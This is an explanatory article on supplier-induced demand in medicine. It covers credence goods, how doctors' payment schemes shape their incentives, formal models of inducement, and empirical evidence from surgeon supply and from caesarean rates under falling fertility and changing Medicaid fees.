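# Supplier-Induced Demand in Medicine and the Design of Payment Schemes

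## What supplier-induced demand is and how doctors are paid

In health economics, supplier-induced demand is care that a doctor persuades a patient to accept despite judging that it is not in the patient's interest. Suppose a woman with a painful knee sees an orthopaedic surgeon, who examines the knee, looks at the scan and recommends an operation. If she agrees, the same surgeon operates and collects a fee for it. If she goes home with a sheet of exercises, the surgeon earns only the consultation fee. She has good reason to want diagnosis and treatment from one person, since a surgeon who has studied her knee is well placed to repair it, but this arrangement also gives the surgeon a financial interest in her decision.

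The surgeon can still give honest advice under this arrangement, and may well recommend the exercises. Since the 1970s, health economists have argued about whether payment shifts such advice, by how much, and whether another payment method would shift it less or merely push it in the opposite direction.

### Why the patient cannot check the advice

Suppose she has the operation, and six months later her knee no longer hurts. The operation may have cured it, but the exercises might have done the same, or the knee might have got better on its own. She can't tell from the lack of pain whether she needed surgery.

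Economists call a service like this a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge whether it was necessary or how good it was, even after receiving it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the term in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, adding it to an older classification of goods by the economist Phillip Nelson. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, illustrate the older classes with petrol, clothes and wine. Buyers already know what petrol is, have to inspect clothes before buying them, and find out about a wine by drinking it.

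The possible frauds are easier to see in car repair, which has the same structure. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, start from the folk advice to ask a mechanic for the old part after a replacement. A customer who has the old part knows that the mechanic did not bill for a replacement that never happened, and one who can judge its wear may also learn whether the car needed a new one.

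The kind of fraud to expect depends on what the customer can verify. If she can see only that the car runs again, a dishonest mechanic does the cheap repair and charges for the expensive one, because doing the expensive repair would cost the mechanic more and bring in no extra money. If she can verify which repair was done, a mechanic who wants to exploit her has to do the expensive repair she did not need. Similarly, the knee patient can tell from her scar that she had an operation, so it is hard to charge her for an imaginary one, and her main risk is a real operation she does not need. Her insurer knows the case mainly from the codes on a claim form, so it is easier to bill falsely.

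Economists also describe the patient as a principal and the doctor as an agent hired to act on the patient's behalf. *The Australian mental health system* gives the standard account, in which a perfect agent follows the patient's interest wherever it conflicts with the agent's own. Inducing demand is one way a doctor can fall short of that standard.

### What counts as inducement

Supplier-induced demand, also called physician-induced demand, exists when a physician influences what care a patient wants "against the physician's interpretation of the best interests of the patient". This definition comes from McGuire (2000), in the handbook survey *Physician agency*, and Johnson (2014), in *Physician-Induced Demand*, treats it as the precise one. A study of Ghana, *Competition and physician-induced demand in a healthcare market with regulated price*, gives examples of such influence. A doctor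 might find that a patient is in good health and not say so, or convince a patient that an illness is worse than it is.

The definition leaves out persuading patients to have care that suits them, which Johnson counts among a physician's responsibilities. A patient with appendicitis who is frightened of surgery, for example, needs a doctor who will talk them into it. The definition also leaves out honest disagreement between doctors. Patients differ in what they stand to gain or lose from a treatment, and doctors differ in training, equipment and experience, so two surgeons may give the woman with the bad knee opposite advice while each follows their own judgement.

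McGuire's definition depends on what the doctor believes, and beliefs can follow income. A surgeon who has earned a living from knee operations for twenty years may sincerely think that most knees need one. By this definition the surgeon induces nothing, however useless the operations are. Some economists instead call demand induced when it exceeds what fully informed patients would have chosen. That would include the sincere surgeon's operations, but it would also put honest error and deliberate exploitation under one label. Labelle, Stoddart and Rice (1994), in *A re-examination of the meaning and importance of supplier-induced demand*, complained that after twenty years of work on the subject, researchers had said little about how inducement affects patients' health. They proposed a framework that considers both how effective the care is and how well the doctor serves as the patient's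 agent. A doctor can be a poor agent and still provide effective care. For example, a doctor short of income might call a patient back for a check that seems pointless and find an early tumour.

Defensive medicine is harder to exclude from the definition of supplier-induced demand. A doctor who orders a scan mainly to avoid a lawsuit is also steering the patient for private reasons, and Johnson accepts that this fits the definition. But research on inducement mostly concerns income, and changing how doctors are paid would not remove their fear of liability.

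Insurance also raises demand because people who pay little or nothing at the point of use go to the doctor more often, even when no one encourages them to. Economists call this moral hazard. *Private hospital accreditation and inducement of care* describes both problems in Ghana. After the national insurance scheme made care free for registered members, visits rose and public facilities became overcrowded. The government gave patients attendance cards that clinics had to fill in at each visit, hoping that the nuisance of fetching a new card would deter unnecessary trips. The cards could only reduce demand that started with patients. Doctors in private hospitals could still gain by suggesting more services, because the scheme paid them for each one. The two problems reinforce each other, since a patient who faces no bill has less reason to question a recommendation.

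McGuire also distinguishes inducement from two other ways doctors can change the quantity of care, both of which work even on well-informed patients. A doctor can offer only a full package, say ten sessions of treatment or none. Because patients cannot buy single sessions from one another, someone who would have preferred six may accept ten. A doctor can also change how often patients come by varying the quality of each visit, for instance the time or attention given. In inducement, the doctor instead influences the patient's preferences, which requires knowing something the patient does not.

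Inducement is difficult to prove because claim forms don't record what the doctor really thought. Researchers have to infer it from how treatment changes when fees, incomes or patients' knowledge change, using formal models of the doctor's choice. Their standard test case is the decision between a caesarean and a vaginal birth.

### From hospital beds to doctors

The suspicion that medical supply creates its own demand is older than the definition, and first arose over hospital beds. Milton Roemer, an American physician and health-services researcher, had helped set up North America's first social insurance programme for hospital care, in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan. From 1959 onwards, his name became attached to the observation that places with more hospital beds per person also have more hospital days per person. In *Milton I. Roemer, 1916–2001*, his widow and colleague Ruth Roemer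 (2001) gave the usual wording of Roemer's law, that in an insured population "a hospital bed built is a bed filled".

The condition about insurance matters because patients who pay the full price of a hospital stay have a strong reason to go home. The law also helped bring about certificate-of-need rules in the United States, which require a hospital to show an unmet need before it builds or expands. *Do More Hospital Beds Lead to Higher Hospitalization Rates?* (Delamater, Messina and colleagues, 2013) counted 35 states with such a programme, 28 of which regulated acute-care beds.

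Roemer's law is weak evidence about doctors' motives. According to Delamater and colleagues, his natural experiment concerned one hospital that added a substantial number of beds, and what Roemer originally meant by the law is open to debate. New beds may fill because people had been waiting for them, or because planners put beds where illness is common. Delamater and colleagues also mention the researcher John Wennberg's suggestion that doctors respond unconsciously to knowing that beds are free. A doctor who admits a borderline patient on a quiet day, and thinks the admission reasonable, has not induced demand in McGuire's sense.

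Robert Evans, an economist at the University of British Columbia, applied the argument to doctors. In *Supplier-Induced Demand* (1974), he argued that because physicians know more than their patients, they can exert "direct, non-price influence" on the demand for their own services. In a textbook market, a seller who wants to sell more has to lower the price or improve the product, but a doctor can also tell patients that they need more care.

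If doctors' economic position affects how strongly they recommend care, training more doctors may increase demand along with supply, because each doctor may have fewer patients and recommend more to each one. Fees might even rise, whereas a standard model predicts that competition will lower them. Evans concluded that governments could not rely on conventional supply-and-demand models when they tried to limit medical prices, correct shortages or restrain unnecessary care. Johnson credits Evans with the concept, while *The Australian mental health system* credits the American economist Victor Fuchs with introducing it to the health insurance literature.

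### The payment schemes

If doctors can influence demand, what they earn by doing so matters, and that depends on the unit of payment. A payer (an insurer, a government or the patient) can pay for each service, each registered patient, hours of work, a whole course of treatment or a result. Each choice gives the provider a different margin on one more service, which is what the provider earns from it after costs, including time.

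Four errors can follow. Overtreatment is care whose extra benefit to the patient is smaller than its extra cost. Undertreatment means leaving out care the patient needed. Upcoding means recording a patient or service in a better-paid category than the facts warrant. It is close to what Dulleck and Kerschbamer call overcharging, where a seller provides the cheap repair the customer needs but bills for the expensive one. Patient selection means attracting profitable patients and avoiding unprofitable ones. Upcoding and patient selection are not inducement, because they can happen without the doctor persuading a patient of anything, but changing the payment scheme to prevent inducement may increase them.

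The table uses invented figures for one extra follow-up visit. The visit costs a medical practice $40 in time and staff, and payment schemes with a full fee pay the practice $60 for it.

| Scheme | What the payer pays for | What one more visit earns | Errors this invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service | Each service, separately | $60 − $40 = $20 gain | Overtreatment; upcoding of services |
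| Capitation | Each registered patient, a fixed sum for a period, whatever care the patient receives | $40 loss | Undertreatment; patient selection; upcoding, if sicker patients bring a higher sum |
| Salary | Working time, regardless of services and patient numbers | Nothing for the doctor, who has more work; the employer bears the cost | Undertreatment |
| Episode payment (also bundled or case payment) | All care in a hospital stay or course of treatment, at one fixed price | $40 loss within the episode; a new episode brings a new payment | Undertreatment within the episode; overtreatment through unnecessary episodes; upcoding; patient selection |
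| Shared savings | Usually the normal fees, plus part of any spending below a target | With a half share: $60 − $40 − $30 = $10 loss | Undertreatment; patient selection; upcoding, if sicker patients raise the target |
| Payment by results (pay-for-performance) | Measured quality or health outcomes, through bonuses or penalties | No bonus, unless the visit improves a measured result | Undertreatment where nobody measures; patient selection; upcoding in the records behind the measure |
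| Mixed payment | A fixed payment plus a partial payment per service | With a $30 part fee: $30 − $40 = $10 loss | Overtreatment or undertreatment, depending on the part fee, usually with a weaker pull |

Under shared savings, the practice still collects its $60 fee, but the visit adds $60 to the payer's spending and so reduces the savings by $60, half of which would have gone to the practice. The practice therefore keeps a net $30 of the fee, the same as under the mixed scheme. This holds only while spending stays below the target. A practice that has no hope of getting its spending below the target, and faces no penalty for missing it, gains $20 from the visit, as under fee-for-service.

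As Johnson notes, capitation gives doctors an incentive to provide less care, the opposite of fee-for-service. The patient is no better able to check the doctor's advice, since "Let's wait and see how the knee does" is as hard for her to judge as "you need an operation". McGuire's definition covers both cases, even though the word "induced" suggests an increase, because a doctor who talks a patient out of care that the doctor thinks she needs is also influencing her demand against her interest.

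The margins give doctors a financial incentive, but conscience, reputation and the wish to finish work on time also influence what they do. The money also does not always go to the doctor giving the advice. A clinic that receives capitation for its patients can pay its doctors a salary, and so can a hospital that charges for each procedure. A salaried surgeon at such a hospital gains nothing directly from another knee operation, but the hospital does, and it may make this clear to the surgeon.

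Few health systems use any one of these schemes in its pure form. Taxi fares combine two kinds of payment for similar reasons. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that the fixed part of the fare encourages drivers to pick up many passengers instead of taking each one the long way round, while the charge for distance makes long trips worth accepting. The OECD's *Better ways to pay for health care* (2016), a survey of mostly rich countries, found that the vast majority of them blended payments in primary care, for example by adding fees to capitation. Blends were also the norm for hospital inpatients, but specialists who treat outpatients were still paid mainly through fee-for-service.

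Payers also adjust the individual payment methods. According to the OECD, nearly all member countries with capitation varied the sum by factors such as age, sex or health, so that doctors would have less reason to skimp on care or turn away patients likely to be expensive. England's payment for hip fractures in frail patients combined two methods from the table. The hospital received a base price for the episode, and a further sum only if it met certain conditions, including operating within 36 hours of the patient's arrival.

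## How a fee can change a recommendation, and how that can be detected

Economists study how far a profit margin changes a doctor's advice by modelling a doctor who wants income but dislikes giving bad advice, and asking how she weighs the two. McGuire and Pauly (1991) built a general model of this kind. Gruber and Owings (1994), in *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery*, adapted it to childbirth, where an obstetrician can recommend a vaginal birth or a better-paid caesarean.

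### Income against conscience

Gruber and Owings write the obstetrician's utility, or overall satisfaction, as U(Y, I), where Y is her income minus the value of the leisure she gives up to earn it, and I is the total amount of inducement she engages in. She dislikes inducing demand, either because it troubles her conscience or because a reputation for needless surgery would drive patients away. An extra dollar adds less to her satisfaction as her income rises, and she minds further inducement more as the total grows.

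She attends B births and applies the same pressure, i, at each of them, so I = B·i. The share of births that end in a caesarean is α(i), which rises with the pressure at a steady rate, α′. A caesarean brings her Y_C and a vaginal birth Y_N, and the model assumes that Y_C is larger. Her income is then

Y = B·[Y_N + α(i)·(Y_C − Y_N)]

If she presses slightly harder at every birth, her income rises by B·α′·(Y_C − Y_N) for each unit of pressure, and her total inducement rises by B. Write U_Y for what one more dollar is worth to her and U_I for what one more unit of inducement does to her utility, which is a negative number. She stops pressing harder when the gain just balances the distaste. B multiplies both sides and cancels, which leaves

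U_Y·α′·(Y_C − Y_N) = −U_I

The left side is the number of extra caesareans that pressure produces, multiplied by the extra income from each and by the value of a dollar to her. The right side is how much she minds applying that pressure. If caesarean and vaginal births earned her the same, the left side would be zero and she would have no financial reason to pressure patients.

Now suppose that fewer women have babies. The obstetrician becomes poorer, a dollar matters more to her, and U_Y rises. The left side exceeds the right, so she presses harder until they balance again. This is the income effect, a change in recommendations caused by a change in the doctor's overall income. An equal cut in both fees has the same result, since it lowers her income without changing the gap between them.

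In this version of the model, the rate of caesareans also rises because the doctor is bothered by the total amount of inducement she does. When there are fewer births, the same pressure at each one adds up to less, so she can press harder at each. Even a doctor who valued every dollar equally would induce as many caesareans as before, and these would be a larger share of all births.

The substitution effect is a shift towards services whose margin has risen relative to others. If Y_C − Y_N shrinks while the doctor's income stays the same, she gains less by performing a caesarean instead of a vaginal birth, so she induces fewer caesareans. If a payer cuts only the caesarean fee, the narrower gap reduces inducement, but the doctor's lower income increases it. Raising the fee for a vaginal birth narrows the gap and raises her income, so both effects reduce inducement. In the model, raising the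 lower fee is therefore the better way to reduce inducement, although it costs the payer more.

The strength of the income effect is an empirical question. McGuire and Pauly showed that their model contains two older theories as extreme cases: doctors maximise profit if there is no income effect, and aim for a target income if it is very strong, making up whatever they lose from a fee cut. McGuire later concluded from the evidence that the target-income theory can be rejected, though he also found support for the idea that doctors pursue goals other than profit.

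The same reasoning extends to a doctor who sells several services or deals with several payers. *Physician behavior for “invisible” treatment*, a study of Korean herbal medicine doctors, restates McGuire's version for two services with margins m₁ and m₂. The doctor induces demand for each service until one more unit of inducement would earn the same from either. That amount equals −U_I/U_Y, her distaste for inducement expressed in dollars. If one payer cuts its fee, its own patients may get more care or less. Johnson points out that the other payers' patients should get more, because the doctor has lost income and those patients are now relatively more profitable. When the payer that cuts its fee covers few of a doctor's patients, her income hardly changes, so the substitution effect is likely to outweigh the income effect. *Physician fees and procedure intensity* (1999) applies this argument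 to Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes.

### Which patients a margin of $400 moves

In the equation, the doctor puts equal pressure on every patient, but patients differ, and a simpler calculation shows which of them are at risk. Suppose that an obstetrician earns $400 more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth, and that she minds a dollar of harm to her patient twice as much as losing a dollar herself. The harm is her own estimate, in dollars, of the pain, risk and recovery that an unneeded caesarean would involve for the patient. She recommends the caesarean whenever the harm is below $200, because twice the harm is then less than the $400 she gains.

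The doctor thinks all four women in the table would do better with a vaginal birth. In the columns headed "poorer", the doctor has lost enough income that each dollar is worth 50% more to her.

| Harm to the patient | Margin $400 | Margin $400, doctor poorer | Margin $200, income unchanged | Margin $200, doctor poorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Caesarean | Caesarean | Caesarean | Caesarean |
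| $120 | Caesarean | Caesarean | Vaginal | Caesarean |
| $250 | Vaginal | Caesarean | Vaginal | Vaginal |
| $1,000 | Vaginal | Vaginal | Vaginal | Vaginal |
| Harm below which she recommends a caesarean | $200 | $300 | $100 | $150 |

A fifth woman, whose placenta blocks the baby's way out, gets a caesarean in every column without any inducement. The fee doesn't change the recommendation for the woman who would lose $1,000 either. It changes recommendations only when the choice is close, so a good deal of inducement could have little effect on average health.

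The last column shows what may happen when a payer halves the margin by cutting the caesarean fee and the doctor feels the loss of income. She recommends caesareans to the same women as before. A researcher who counted operations would see no change and might conclude that money does not influence her, although two of the four women are having operations she thinks they should not have.

### Beliefs and diagnostic skill

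Unlike the obstetrician in the example, real doctors have to estimate how much harm each operation would do, and some estimate it better than others. *Doctor Decision Making and Patient Outcomes* (Currie, MacLeod and Musen, 2025) sets out a model in which payment, beliefs and skill all affect the doctor's decision.

Each patient either needs an intensive treatment, such as an operation, or would do better without it. The doctor cannot see which. Her examination gives her something like a score, which centres on +1 for patients who need the operation and on −1 for those who do not, with random error around each. The error is smaller the greater her diagnostic skill, γ. She operates when the score reaches a threshold, τ*, and the best threshold by her own lights is

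τ* = b*/γ², where b* = ½·[ln(Δ_L/Δ_H) + ln(p_L/p_H)]

p_H is the share of her patients she believes need the operation, and p_L is the share she believes do not. Δ_H is what she gains by operating on a patient who needs it, counting both the benefit to the patient and her extra payment. Δ_L is what she gains by not operating on a patient who does not need it, which is the benefit to that patient minus the payment she gives up. Extra pay for operating lowers the threshold because it raises Δ_H and lowers Δ_L, and believing that more patients need the operation also lowers it.

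The figures below apply this formula to invented doctors who each value the right treatment at $1,000 for either kind of patient. A doctor of ordinary skill has γ = 1 and a highly skilled one has γ = 2.

| Doctor | Operates on patients who do not need it | Operates on patients who need it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary skill, no extra pay, believes 1 in 5 need it | 5% | 62% |
| Ordinary skill, $400 extra, believes 1 in 5 need it | 10% | 77% |
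| High skill, no extra pay, believes 1 in 5 need it | 1% | 95% |
| High skill, $400 extra, believes 1 in 5 need it | 2% | 97% |
| Ordinary skill, no extra pay, believes half need it | 16% | 84% |

The extra $400 doubles the rate of needless operations by the ordinary doctor and barely affects the skilled one, who can usually tell what her patient needs. If the payment exceeded $1,000, either doctor would operate on everybody, whatever the examination showed. Because of the payment, some patients who need the operation also get it when they would otherwise have missed out. The doctor in the last row earns nothing extra but operates needlessly more often than any of the others. By McGuire's definition she has not induced demand, even if she is wrong about how many patients need surgery and her patients suffer for it.

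A large difference between two doctors' operation rates need not come from money. Currie and colleagues describe a study of radiologists who checked randomly assigned patients' chest X-rays for pneumonia. Patients with missed pneumonia tended to come back to hospital, so the researchers could work out how often each radiologist missed a case or raised a false alarm. If the radiologists had differed only in how readily they diagnosed pneumonia, those with fewer misses would have had more false alarms, and their results would have fallen along a single curve. Instead, the results were widely scattered, mostly because some radiologists were better at reading X-rays than others.

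### Why equal margins should produce honest advice

Gruber and Owings's obstetrician has no reason to induce demand when both types of birth earn her the same. Dulleck and Kerschbamer reach a similar result for sellers with hardly any conscience. Their expert can provide a cheap treatment, which cures only a minor problem, or an expensive one, which cures a minor or a major problem. She posts a price for each before the customer arrives.

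The expert sells everyone whichever treatment has the higher margin, even if it is the cheap one and cannot cure some customers. She gains nothing by lying only when the margins are equal, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that she then tells the truth. Customers can work out her incentives from the price list and will pay more to an expert whose prices give her no reason to cheat. Sellers therefore choose equal margins, and the market produces honest advice without a regulator.

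The result depends on demanding assumptions. All customers are equally likely to have the major problem and value a cure equally. A diagnosed customer must accept treatment from the same expert. Customers can verify which treatment they received, and they know what each treatment costs the expert. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call this last assumption "obviously" very strong. Their model also leaves out the effort of diagnosis, so an expert never misdiagnoses through carelessness.

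Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter tested the theory in a laboratory market with 936 participants. According to the theory, the market should work well if customers can verify the treatment, or if the seller is liable for failing to cure them. In the experiment, liability made a crucial difference. Verifiability had at best a minor effect, which is evidence against the idea that sellers will set honest prices on their own.

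In medicine, however, an insurer or a government often sets the fees, and could make margins equal without waiting for the market to do so. Hu and Lei (2023), in *Credibility in Credence Goods Markets*, studied a related model with prices imposed from outside and found that the best outcome for society is one in which margins are equal and the expert discloses everything.

Fee equalisation, which means setting the same fee for alternative treatments of one condition, removes the financial reason to prefer one of them only if they also cost the doctor the same. Suppose that exercises for a bad knee cost a clinic $100 to provide and an operation costs it $2,000. With a fee of $1,500 for either, the clinic would earn $1,400 on the exercises and lose $500 on the operation, and patients who needed surgery might have trouble getting it. Fees of $300 and $2,200 would leave a margin of $200 on each.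 To set fees this way, the payer has to know the costs, including the value of the doctor's time. One fee schedule can't equalise margins for every doctor at every hour, because that value differs between doctors and may be higher at night than during the day.

### What would count as evidence of inducement

Given these models, an obvious test is to change a fee and see whether treatment changes. This is a good way to find out whether payment affects care, but a poor test of whether doctors mislead patients.

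A clinic that sells treatment only in fixed courses can lengthen the course when the fee rises, even if its patients know as much medicine as its staff. The amount of care then changes with the fee without any deception. For this reason, Johnson regards a shift between treatments after a fee change as uninformative about inducement. A lower fee may also attract more patients if they pay part of the bill. And the income and substitution effects can cancel out and hide inducement, as the table of four women showed.

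A shock to the doctor's income is a better test. If the clinic with the well-informed patients loses money on its investments, the most profitable length of a course stays the same, so the clinic has no reason to change what it offers. A doctor who minds being poorer and can influence what her patients want does have a reason to change what she offers. According to *Mind the information gap*, a study of childbirth in Taiwan, such a test requires a change in the doctor's income that comes from outside, and two treatments that can replace each other but earn her different amounts.

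A test like this can miss inducement. As Johnson notes, it tests for inducement and an income effect together, and a doctor whose behaviour does not depend on her income may induce as much in good years as in bad ones. A positive result is also weak evidence about whether the extra care was worthless. Jacobson, Chang and colleagues, in *Physician Agency and Patient Survival* (2017), point out that care may increase because doctors start pushing ineffective treatment or because they stop rationing effective treatment.

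Researchers can also compare patients with different levels of medical knowledge. If doctors exploit patients' ignorance, other doctors should be the hardest to exploit and should have fewer operations. But according to Wilensky and Rossiter (1983), in *The Relative Importance of Physician-induced Demand in the Demand for Medical Care*, a 1974 study by John Bunker and Byron Brown found that physicians and their spouses had operation rates 25 to 30 percent higher than the general population. A later Swiss survey, described by Johnson, did fit the prediction, with the average person a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family.

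Neither comparison is strong evidence, because doctors' families differ from other families in more than knowledge. They may be healthier, have better insurance or think more highly of surgery. An experiment can reduce this problem by sending the same kind of patient to every doctor. Johnson describes one in China in which actors visited doctors who had a financial incentive to prescribe. The actors who showed no knowledge of when the drugs were appropriate got prescriptions 25 percent more often than those who did. But a doctor might have taken the knowledgeable remark as a hint that the patient didn't want drugs.

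*Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2013) compares physicians giving birth, who have more medical knowledge, with similar mothers who are not physicians, and examines how each group's treatment varies with the obstetrician's financial incentives. If physician mothers merely had different preferences, there would be no obvious reason for the difference between the groups to depend on how the obstetrician is paid.

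### More surgeons, more operations

Before researchers had good shocks to doctors' incomes to study, they tested Evans's argument that more doctors mean more demand by using the number of doctors in an area as a proxy for pressure on their incomes. The best-known study of this kind is Fuchs's *The Supply of Surgeons and the Demand for Operations* (1978).

He had good reasons for choosing surgery. Operations are easier to count than "care", and American surgeons were not busy. They averaged 150 to 200 operations a year and considered 400 to 500 a full workload, so new surgeons were probably not just working through a queue of patients who already needed operations. Such a queue is one innocent explanation for new hospital beds filling up. Shorter travel and waiting times were also unlikely to lead many people to have an operation, though they might lead people to see a doctor.

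The main difficulty was separating cause from effect, since surgeons may move to places where people want surgery. Fuchs first predicted how many surgeons each area would have from characteristics that make a place attractive to live in, such as whether it was metropolitan and how much its hotels and motels took per resident. Surgeons tended to live in areas that attracted tourists. He then used household surveys from 1963 and 1970, which divided the United States into 22 areas, to check whether areas with more predicted surgeons had more operations. If hotel receipts affect surgery only by attracting surgeons, any link between predicted surgeon numbers and operations must come from the surgeons' effect on operations.

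Fuchs found that areas with 10 percent more surgeons had about 3 percent more operations. Fees were also higher in those areas, which Evans's argument had left open as a possibility. The effect was stronger for operations that physicians rated as less urgent, which fits the idea that inducement affects decisions in close cases. He called the results "less than definitive" because he had few areas and some poor data. He was also puzzled that, if surgeons could raise fees where they were numerous, they did not raise them even more where they were scarce. He suggested that surgeons in those places perhaps already earned enough. Jerry Cromwell and Janet Mitchell repeated the study in 1986 with more data and smaller areas, and Johnson reports that they found a smaller effect, a 1.3 percent increase in elective surgery.

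Critics doubted that the first stage had solved the problem. Wilensky and Rossiter argued that areas with many doctors also differ in income, illness, insurance and preferences for medical care, all of which affect how much care people want. Gruber and Owings made the same objection to the characteristics that Fuchs used for his prediction, since wealthier and more urban areas may have more generous insurance. Patients also travel for care. Fuchs estimated that people living outside metropolitan areas had about 30 percent of their operations in metropolitan areas, so the number of surgeons near a patient's home was often a poor measure of the supply available to that patient. He tried to allow for this with an extra variable.

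Dranove and Wehner (1994), in *Physician-Induced Demand for Childbirths*, tested the two-stage method by applying it to childbirth, a service that doctors can hardly induce. An obstetrician may persuade a pregnant woman to have a caesarean but has very little influence over whether she gets pregnant. Yet the method produced "evidence" that more obstetricians cause more births. Dranove and Wehner concluded that this happened because the first stage failed to isolate differences in supply from differences in demand, and because border crossing was inadequately treated. Fuchs had left childbirth out of his own count of operations because it depends mainly on how many women conceive, which is also why it was a good test of his method.

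Fuchs could still be right about surgeons, because the method might mislead badly for births and only slightly for hernias. But if the method can indicate inducement where there is almost none, a positive result for surgery is weak evidence. Averaging many such studies would not make it stronger, because they could all share the same fault.

If surgeons were inducing demand, the extra care should show up mainly as more treatment per patient, because a surgeon can press an operation only on someone who has come to see her. *Explaining the Association Between Surgeon Supply and Utilization*, which covered general surgeons, orthopaedic surgeons, urologists and eye surgeons, reported that where surgeons were plentiful, more people saw one for the first time, but those who did received no more care than patients elsewhere. That looks more like easier access, or family doctors who refer more readily,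 than persuasion by surgeons.

Wilensky and Rossiter used a household survey that recorded who had arranged each visit to a doctor. In 1977, doctors had arranged about 39 percent of visits outside hospital wards, usually at the end of a previous visit. Much of that must have been sensible follow-up, so Wilensky and Rossiter looked at whether doctors arranged more visits where they had more competitors, which could plausibly reflect self-interest, or for sicker patients, which would probably reflect medical need. According to Johnson, they found even smaller effects of competition than Cromwell and Mitchell did.

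Gruber and Owings used a fall in the US birth rate to test for induced demand, so their test didn't rely on where doctors choose to live. Births per head fell by 13.5 percent between 1970 and 1982, and by very different amounts from state to state, as couples married later, used more reliable contraception and divorced more often. Obstetricians lost income for reasons outside their control, but they could earn more per delivery by performing caesarean sections.

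## Caesarean births and the fee for a caesarean

Caesareans became the standard test of inducement because there are only two ways to deliver a baby, obstetricians are usually paid more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth, and deciding when to operate during a long labour is often a matter of judgement.

Caesareans rose from 5.5 percent of American deliveries in 1970 to 24 percent in 1989. They were the most common major operation in American hospitals in 1989, according to Keeler and Brodie's *Economic Incentives in the Choice between Vaginal Delivery and Cesarean Section*. Doctors that year charged an average of $2,053 for a caesarean and $1,492 for a vaginal birth.

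The extra $561 may not pay for extra work. A caesarean takes surgical skill, but it is usually quicker than a labour and can be scheduled. Gruber and Owings cite a 1993 rating of doctors' workloads that rated vaginal birth as more work. Johnson and Rehavi cite a later Medicare scale that rates a caesarean as about an eighth more work, though they add that people dispute it. On either rating, the difference in work looks smaller than the difference in price.

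Doctors have little discretion over some births. For instance, guidelines recommend a planned caesarean for a baby lying sideways, and in the 1970s nearly every American woman with a previous caesarean had another. Most of doctors' discretion is over first caesareans in labours that began normally. Johnson and Rehavi point out that guidelines give little direction on how long to let a stalled labour continue, and that a woman in labour can hardly get a second opinion elsewhere.

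### When fewer babies were born

Gruber and Owings used a national survey of hospital discharges, covering more than 250,000 births between 1970 and 1982, to test whether the caesarean rate rose most in the states where births per head fell most. They compared each state with itself over time, removed the national trend, and controlled for the mother's age, race and marital status, any earlier caesarean, and the size and ownership of the hospital. A 10 percent fall in births per head was associated with a rise of 0.97 percentage points in the caesarean rate.

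Later papers disagree about this number. *Mind the information gap* gives it as 0.6 points. The 0.97 comes from a 1994 draft, which also gives 0.6, but for a 10 percent rise in obstetricians per birth, so someone may have copied the wrong figure. Johnson and Rehavi summarise Gruber and Owings's 1996 article as finding a rise of 1 point when obstetricians' incomes fall by 5 percent. That agrees with 0.97, because obstetricians earned about half their income from obstetrics, so a 10 percent fall in births would cost them about 5 percent of it.

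The extra caesareans recovered very little of the lost income. A typical obstetrician delivered 168 babies a year, so one more caesarean per hundred births brought in about $940, or 0.5 percent of an average income of $194,300. She would have had to add ten times as many caesareans to recover the whole loss.

Lost income explained less than half of the growth in caesareans. The rate of first caesareans rose by 9.1 percentage points over the period, and Gruber and Owings attribute 1.45 points of that, or 16 percent, to falling fertility. Their estimate doubles to 32 percent if they also count the growing number of obstetricians as an outside pressure on incomes. The lower figure is safer because doctors choose where to practise and which specialty to enter. Medical habits were also changing. American doctors delivered 11.6 percent of breech babies by caesarean in 1970 and 80 percent in 1984.

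Another possible explanation is that births became riskier in the states where fertility fell. Gruber and Owings controlled for the share of very small and very large babies, newborn deaths and the share of first births, and the result hardly changed. Doctors did record more fetal distress where fertility fell. This might mean that the babies were in more danger, or that doctors who wanted to operate recorded distress to justify it.

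The differences between insurance groups are harder to explain by risk. Among women with private insurance, whose caesareans paid doctors the most, a 10 percent fall in fertility went with a rise of 1.15 percentage points in the caesarean rate. Among uninsured women, who often left much of the bill unpaid, the rise was 0.65 points. The caesarean rate also responded as strongly when a state's fertility recovered as when it fell, so doctors seem to have been able to move back towards vaginal births.

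Two periods fit the theory poorly, though. Gruber and Owings mention that American fertility fell dramatically between 1960 and 1965 without a widespread turn to caesareans. They suggest that income pressure leads to more caesareans only in combination with other factors, such as the fetal monitors that later gave doctors more reasons to operate. Between 1989 and 1996, fertility fell by 10.1 percent and the caesarean rate fell by 13.3 percent, which looks like the opposite of what the theory predicts.

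The usual reply is that managed care spread rapidly in those years. Managed-care insurers contract with selected doctors and control what they pay for, and they often removed the financial reason to prefer a caesarean. This explanation fits the model, but it was proposed after the event, and managed care has not always reduced caesareans. *Financial and regulatory interventions to reduce unnecessary caesarean sections* (Zahroh, Hazfiarini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 attempts to lower caesarean rates, including an American managed-care programme that narrowed patients' choice of provider and under which caesareans may have increased.

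Evidence from Taiwan contradicts the theory more directly. Births there were falling between 1996 and 2004, and the national insurer paid almost twice as much for a caesarean as for a vaginal birth. *Mind the information gap* covers 2.2 million deliveries from those years. Falling fertility did not bring more caesareans for women with little medical knowledge than for women doctors, doctors' relatives and the well paid, as it should have if obstetricians were exploiting ignorance. Obstetricians may have made up lost income by admitting more women to hospital for drugs that delay premature labour, but they did this regardless of the women's medical knowledge.

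In Taiwan, the chance of a caesarean at the mother's request rose as fertility fell. Women who have fewer children may value each birth more and choose surgery because they think it is safer. The same could have happened in some American states in the 1970s, which would account for part of the 0.97 points but would not by itself explain why the response was weaker among the uninsured.

### When the fee gap changed

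Falling fertility lowers obstetricians' incomes but doesn't change their fees. Economists studied the effect of fees using Medicaid, because each American state sets its own Medicaid fees and states change them at different times.

*Physician fees and procedure intensity* (1999), by Jonathan Gruber, John Kim and Dina Mayzlin, used hospital records from 1988 to 1992. According to Johnson and Rehavi, it found that the caesarean rate rose by 0.7 percentage points for each $100 that Medicaid added to the gap between its fees for caesarean and vaginal births. The substitution effect evidently outweighed the income effect.

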